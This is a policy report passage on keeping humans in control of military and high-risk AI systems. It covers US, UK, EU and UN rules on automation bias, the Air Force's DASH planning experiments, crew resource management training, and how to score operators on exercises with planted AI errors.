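The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It covers military AI in general. One clause asks states to train people who use such systems, or approve their use, so that they understand the systems' limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This includes commanders who authorise a system as well as soldiers who operate it. The declaration also recommends testing throughout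 a system's life and safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But it is voluntary, and no outside body checks whether states comply.

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, puts into practice five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022. One requires that the relevant people understand AI systems and their outputs. Another requires clear responsibility and defined means of human control throughout a system's life. As in the American directive, the form of control depends on how the system is used. A team could meet the requirement by giving an operator a veto, or by restricting where and when a system may run.

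These rules leave the armed forces a lot of discretion. This is partly reasonable, because a human veto that suits a strike on a building could get a ship's crew killed during a missile attack. But it also means that the organisation that wants to use a weapon largely decides how much human judgement is appropriate for it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out the operator's powers more explicitly than the other rules do. It applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act also explicitly names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it.

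Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for countering this bias. The provider must enable awareness of it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider can put a warning on the screen but cannot see that a hospital or personnel department has doubled its staff's workload. The deployer controls the workload but may know little about where the system fails.

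Awareness is also a modest goal, because people can know a rule and still break it, as the pilots did with their own rule about fire messages. A provider could satisfy the wording with a notice that changes nobody's behaviour, and a regulator would struggle to prove that an overseer had not been "aware".

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can make exceptions in policing, migration and asylum. Separate verification matters because two people who reach their own answers can at least discover that they disagree. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, a second crew member who shared the same display made no difference.

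These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 set the start date at 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Gernandt & Danielsson's *G&D Monthly Digest September 2026* (2026). The regulation also simplified a separate duty to promote AI literacy among staff. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

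Italy has gone further, with a decree in force since 30 September 2026 that introduces criminal penalties for failing to adopt required human oversight of high-risk AI, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. On that description, the offence applies to whoever should have set up the oversight, not to an overseer who misses an error. That would shift some responsibility from the operator in Elish's crumple zone back towards management.

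### The UN talks

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. The group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons spent three years on the elements of a possible agreement. Its draft *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase combined the American term with the campaigners' term but left out "meaningful". The draft also recommended training for commanders and operators, understandable interfaces, realistic simulations and measures against automation bias.

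Most of these clauses used "should". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by a coalition of campaign groups, argued that the part containing the measures on training and automation bias ought to be legally binding. The draft also recommended that operators be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon be able to destroy or neutralise itself. A weapon with a self-destruct timer could meet that recommendation even if its operator could not stop it.

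The draft covered only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. A soldier who must approve each target is intervening, so the draft probably would not cover her console. Its clause on automation bias would apply to a commander who launches an autonomous weapon, but perhaps not to an operator who approves a machine's recommendations.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It still requires human control and judgement for compliance with the law. However, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes that removed references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Explainability and traceability matter for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition,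 because it is harder to hold someone answerable for a weapon whose behaviour nobody can explain or reconstruct. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. Human Rights Watch does not list the clauses on training or automation bias among the deletions.

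States already disagree about what the adopted words mean. According to another automatic transcript from the United Nations, Türkiye quoted them as "control and human judgment" and said for the record that they create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Before the adoption, Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked states to put "human" before both "control" and "judgment". Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes.

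The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, and that the expert group will recommend whether it should be binding. Around 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to a Reuters report summarised in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but also a glass half full or half empty, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

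### Who must test the human check

The rules differ more in their legal force than in what they ask of operators.

| Rule | Legal force | Who needs training | Power to override | Required testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding on the US military | Operators and commanders | Depends on the weapon; procedures to deactivate functions | Realistic tests of the weapon |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary | People who use military AI or approve its use | Recommends safeguards such as deactivation | Recommends tests throughout the system's life |
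| JSP 936 | Binding within the British Ministry of Defence | Relevant staff, according to their role | Defined means of human control, but no universal veto | Tests and assurance throughout the system's life |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, with duties from December 2027 | People whom the deployer assigns to oversight | Yes, including a way to stop the system | Tests of the system before sale |
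| UN draft, December 2025 | None | Commanders and operators | Recommends timely deactivation, self-destruction or similar | Recommends tests and realistic simulations |

An override can fail because the button doesn't stop the machine or because the operator doesn't press it when she should. Engineers can test the button by pressing it. To test operators, they would have to give them a mixture of right and wrong advice under a realistic workload and count how much of each they reject. None of the five rules sets a minimum share of wrong advice that operators must catch or a maximum share of right advice that they may reject. A weapon or a hiring system can therefore pass its tests even if its operator accepts all the advice it gives.

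*Human review*, guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, is part of a framework for auditing organisations that use AI. It says reviewers should have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge a system's decisions. It identifies automation bias as a cause of reviews that are not meaningful, and warns that a review may be ineffective without structured testing. But the framework is about personal data, and auditors will use it to examine employers and public services rather than air-defence crews.

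## Training programmes and exercises in use

Armed forces, airlines and hospitals train people who work with automated systems. Some courses explain AI in general, and others teach people to operate a particular tool or to speak up to colleagues. The published results rarely show whether trainees got better at telling a machine's good advice from its bad.

### AI courses in the armed forces

The Pentagon's 2020 AI education strategy divides staff into six groups by what they need to learn, from people who lead AI work to end users who "employ" it. A soldier at an air-defence console, for example, is an end user. A general course can teach her that software makes mistakes when its training data are incomplete, but she also needs to know that her own console ignores transponder signals.

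In December 2025 the Pentagon launched its GenAI.mil chatbot service and offered free training to all staff, partly to build their confidence in using AI. Confidence helps people who would otherwise ignore a useful tool, but it would not have helped the analyst whose chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, judges that the technology is advancing faster than the testing and training that service members need to trust it in combat.

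West Point requires every cadet to study computing, whatever their degree subject. A comparison of its cadets with young civilians could not isolate the effect of teaching, so it does not show whether the curriculum works.

Advice to the Army mostly favours practice over lectures. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) compares working with AI to serving in a good small unit, where members can recognise one another's silhouette and gait in the dark. Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, wants soldiers to use prototype AI systems repeatedly in realistic exercises to learn their strengths and weaknesses, as they would a colleague's. He prefers this to having the AI explain itself, because in experiments explanations made people defer more without making the team more accurate. That claim is too sweeping, since explanations did help people in maze tasks when the mazes were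 largest and the explanations were easy to check. Lessons from practice can also go out of date. If an update changes where the software fails, a soldier may keep checking for the old fault and miss the new one.

Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, argue that the military should train and check AI operators continuously, as it does aircrew. They also recommend teaching operators how people come to trust machines too much, reasoning that people correct a bad habit once they notice it. The cockpit experiments only partly support this, because a lesson on automation bias reduced one kind of error but had no clear effect on the other.

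Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, thinks units should practise for times when AI is wrong or unavailable, just as they practise with maps and compasses in case they lose satellite navigation. He proposes experiments at the Army's combat training centres that would vary stress and fatigue and measure how soldiers' use of AI changes. A sleep-deprived unit, for example, might make many more errors than a rested one. Hay acknowledges that no one yet knows how automation bias will appear in Army units under combat stress.

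### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In the US Air Force's DASH experiments (short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), military personnel try out AI planning tools in simulated battles. The main purpose is to develop software. Companies build the tools quickly, and the operators tell them what needs fixing.

In DASH 2, held in 2025, human staff and AI tools matched aircraft and weapons to targets. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, one of the programme's leaders, said the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also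 reports that the tools could propose bad or nonsensical options.

The official account, Air University's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, says the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Even if 90% of 6,000 solutions are valid, 600 are not, and checking all 6,000 at a minute each would take 100 hours. In practice an operator would see only a few of the 300 or so solutions to each problem, so her choice would depend heavily on how the software ranked them.

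DASH 3 produced the best-known result later in 2025. The Air Force reported on the military news service DVIDS that it had judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. The tools took less than a minute to produce their plans, while people took about 19 minutes.

The comparison is uneven because the 97% is the score of the best tool from seven teams, while the 48% describes human performance in general. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports further caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme. None of the tools was ready for operational use. The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress, and one participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants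 and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so that its software could read them.

The 97% figure also measures only the quality of the plans. The Air Force's account does not include the share of bad plans operators caught or the share of good plans they rejected. If the tool is 97% accurate, operators would improve on it only if they rejected bad plans at more than 32 times the rate at which they rejected good ones. People who produced a viable plan less than half the time might find that hard, though it is often easier to spot a flaw in a plan than to devise a good one.

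The Air Force reports that operators' trust in the tools rose during the experiment. One lieutenant said some of the output amounted to "about 80% solutions", which she found a good starting point. More trust is an improvement if the tool's plans are nearly always sound, but it could be dangerous with a tool like the one in DASH 2 that was right 70% of the time.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes how the Air Force linked three tools from different companies in May 2026. One identified possible targets and other entities, another matched them with available forces, and the third generated plans. A captain said his team completed five or six taskings in the time one used to take. But if each tool is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 91% of the time.

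Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that showed operators and developers measurements of the decision process after each trial. Organisers could also use such trials to test how well operators check plans, by planting flawed ones and counting how many the operators catch.

The programme also uses some terms in its own way. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund uses "human on the loop" to mean that the computer ranks and recommends options and a person makes the final decision. Elsewhere the phrase usually means that the machine acts unless someone stops it. A soldier who moves between programmes needs to know which meaning applies, because it determines whether the machine acts if she does nothing.

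### Crew resource management

Airlines have been teaching people to challenge authority the longest. In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The other crew members knew that fuel was low but did not get the captain to act. After this and similar accidents, NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United started a course in 1981. American regulators later made such training, now called crew resource management, compulsory for airlines.

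Captains learn to invite questions, and junior pilots learn how to raise them. In one common method, the junior pilot gets the captain's attention, says she is concerned, describes the problem, proposes a solution and asks whether the captain agrees. Crews practise in simulators and then discuss what they did.

*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 evaluations of crew resource management training. Trainees generally liked it, and many studies found better attitudes, knowledge or behaviour. The evidence could not show whether the courses prevented accidents, which are so rare that an airline would need many years to detect a difference.

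Pilots also practise without automation. Under a 2013 American rule, airline pilots must use simulators to practise flying by hand after losing reliable speed readings, the failure that preceded the Air France accident. An officer's thesis summarised in Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* recommends that the Air Force revise its crew resource management to emphasise manual flying. Casner's simulator study suggests that pilots should also practise tracking their position and dealing with failed instruments, which gave the pilots in the study more trouble than hand-flying.

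Hospitals have adapted the airlines' methods. AHRQ and the Department of Defense released the TeamSTEPPS programme in 2006, and AHRQ revised it in 2023. It teaches staff to escalate an objection in three steps: "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable", "this is a safety issue". If their first objection gets no response, they must repeat it, and then go to a more senior person if necessary.

The Department of Veterans Affairs introduced similar training for surgical teams. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) found in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* that annual deaths after surgery fell by 18% at 74 trained hospitals and by 7% at 34 still waiting for training. In a matched comparison, the decline was about 50% greater at the trained hospitals, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But hospitals were not randomly assigned to the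 training, and the programme also introduced briefings and checklists, so speaking up may not explain the improvement.

Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, randomly assigned practising anaesthetists to take a workshop on speaking up before or after a simulated operation. Those who took the workshop first did not speak up more effectively during the simulation than those who took it afterwards.

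### Challenging a captain and challenging a machine

Junior pilots who need to challenge a captain have often already noticed the problem, but hesitate because the captain outranks them and may be offended. A soldier using AI software has no reason to fear offending it, and is more likely to miss its error altogether because nothing prompted a check. Assertiveness training does little to help soldiers notice such errors, though aviation's habit of cross-checking instruments might help.

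A captain can also answer a junior pilot's challenge. He may know something she does not, or he may realise his mistake. The air-defence software keeps displaying "hostile" whatever the operator says. A chatbot can reply to an objection, but it may accept a mistaken one or fluently defend a wrong answer, so its reply is weak evidence of who is right.

Crew resource management relies on people talking to one another, and automation can make them talk less. In NASA experiments that Hay describes, crews whose electronic checklists gave automated cues talked less before deciding and followed wrong cues more often than crews with paper checklists.

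Aviation's techniques were developed for challenging other people, so they should transfer best when the main obstacle is another person. Suppose a commander wants to strike 1,000 targets in a day and an analyst doubts one that the software has listed. To stop that strike, she has to challenge the commander's timetable as well as the list. The techniques can also help someone defend a machine's correct advice. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the collision-avoidance system's command to climb, and a more insistent objection might have saved both aircraft.

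Researchers could test whether a course in crew resource management also helps people challenge machines by giving it to half of a group, then exposing everyone to wrong advice from a senior colleague and from a machine. If the course improved responses only to the colleague, an army could not rely on it to protect against automation bias.

### What a course could contain

A course for console operators could start with the failures of the software they will use. The instructor would list the signals it ignores, the aircraft it misidentified in tests and the situations in which it does better than people, and would need to update the list whenever the software changed. Another officer's thesis in the Air University collection proposes that drone crews learn about AI's limits together with military lawyers, who could explain what the crews must verify before an attack.

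Operators would then practise on seeded errors, mistakes that an instructor plants to see whether trainees notice them. These should include both false "hostile" labels and attackers that the software fails to flag, because the Berlin students who practised with missed alarms did not become more careful about wrong diagnoses. The instructor should also include correct labels that look suspicious, such as a "hostile" label on an attacker imitating an airliner's flight path, because otherwise trainees could get a perfect score by rejecting every label that looks odd.

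A third thesis in the collection recommends training operators with and without automation, so that they know what a system can do, when to override it and how to work if it fails. The sessions without automation would also show the instructor which aircraft a soldier can identify better than the software does, and so where her disagreement is most useful. Nobody has established how often operators need to practise unaided to keep their skills.

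A script for objecting has to fit the time available. An operator with ten seconds to decide can say "Hold fire: civilian signal, climbing", which gives the action and the evidence. Planners with an hour can object in more detail. *The Good Operation*, a handbook that the British Ministry of Defence wrote in 2018 after the inquiry into the Iraq war, includes a guide to making a "reasonable challenge" and says that anyone may make one.

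People who delay an action in good faith need protection if they turn out to be wrong. Many airlines let either pilot call off a landing without fear of blame, even if the landing would have been safe. An army could apply the same rule to strikes on fixed buildings, where a delay usually does little harm. The rule would have to state where it applies, because it could not cover incoming missiles. Commanders should take part in the exercise too, because if a commander reprimands a trainee for holding up a strike for a plausible but mistaken reason, the class will learn to ignore the rule.

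### Scoring an exercise

Suppose a trainee works through 200 cases with an aid that is right in 180, gives a wrong recommendation in ten, and misses a problem in the other ten.

| What the aid did | Cases | What the trainee did | Correct team decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right answer | 180 | Rejected 9 | 171 |
| Gave a wrong recommendation | 10 | Corrected 6 | 6 |
| Missed a problem | 10 | Found 3 | 3 |
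| Total | 200 | | 180 (90%) |

The trainee and the aid together score 90%, the same as the aid would alone. A trainee who accepted everything without looking would also score 90%, as would one who caught 18 of the 20 errors but rejected 18 right answers. Those two trainees need different training, so the instructor should report separately what share of the wrong recommendations the trainee corrected, what share of the problems the aid missed she found, and what share of the right answers she rejected. Here the figures are 60%, 30% and 5%. The first two suggest that she checks what the aid shows her but seldom searches for what it leaves out.

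Her nine wrong rejections cancel out her nine corrections only if all mistakes are equally serious. The score sheet also has to record what each rejection would have led to, because one may cause a brief delay and another may cause an attack on an airliner.

Ten errors of each kind are too few to measure one person's ability. With six corrections out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%. For the missed problems, the range is about 7% to 65%, so she may not actually be worse at finding them. The range for rejected right answers is narrower, roughly 2% to 9%, because it comes from 180 cases.

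Luck matters a great deal in such a small test. An operator who corrects 60% of wrong recommendations on average will score eight or more out of ten about one time in six, and four or fewer about as often. If she scores six before a course and eight after it, she may have learned nothing. To measure a rate near 60% to within about ten percentage points, an instructor would need about 90 wrong recommendations. At the same error rate, that means some 1,800 cases, which would take 15 hours at 30 seconds each.

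Pooling the results of a class is more practical. If twenty trainees each face ten wrong recommendations, they provide 200 responses, which is enough to judge the course fairly well if the errors vary. The pooled results still would not show which trainees are ready to work at a console.

### Why seeding many errors misleads

The instructor could get a more precise score by planting more errors, but the exercise would then be less like the real task. Suppose the aid is wrong in 100 of the 200 cases, and the trainee again catches 45% of the errors and rejects 5% of the right answers. She corrects 45 wrong answers and rejects five right ones, which raises the team's accuracy from 50% to 70%. If she behaves the same way with an aid that is right in 990 of 1,000 real cases, she corrects four or five wrong answers and rejects about 50 right ones. The exercise would make her look like an excellent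 safeguard, although she would lower the team's accuracy at work.

Her behaviour would probably change as well, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. An operator who catches most errors in an exercise full of them may catch a much smaller share in a month with few errors.

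Practice with frequent errors is still useful. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of search practice with common targets and immediate feedback. The participants then found more of the rare targets, mainly because they had become more willing to report one. That willingness also produces false alarms, so after such practice trainers need to count how often operators reject good advice.

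An army could use short sessions with many planted AI errors to teach operators what failures look like, then test them separately in long, mostly uneventful shifts. Because each shift would contain few errors, the army could spread the testing over months of routine exercises to collect enough of them. Instructors should tell trainees that they plant errors and roughly how common real ones are, so that trainees do not carry the suspicion suited to the short sessions into their work.

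Airports already test screeners during real shifts, using software that adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of an ordinary bag and then notifies the screener that it was a test. Airports can do this safely because the worst result is usually a short delay. An army could not safely plant a false "hostile" label on a console connected to live missiles, so it would have to use recorded tracks or a simulator, where soldiers know that no one will die.

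Scoring also requires a right answer, which exists for an aircraft's identity but often not for a plan. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available. An instructor can plant a definite flaw in a plan, such as reliance on a sensor that cannot see through the forecast cloud, and record whether the trainee finds it. But if a trainee rejects a plan because he thinks the enemy will react differently than the plan assumes, the instructor cannot mark that judgement in the same way.
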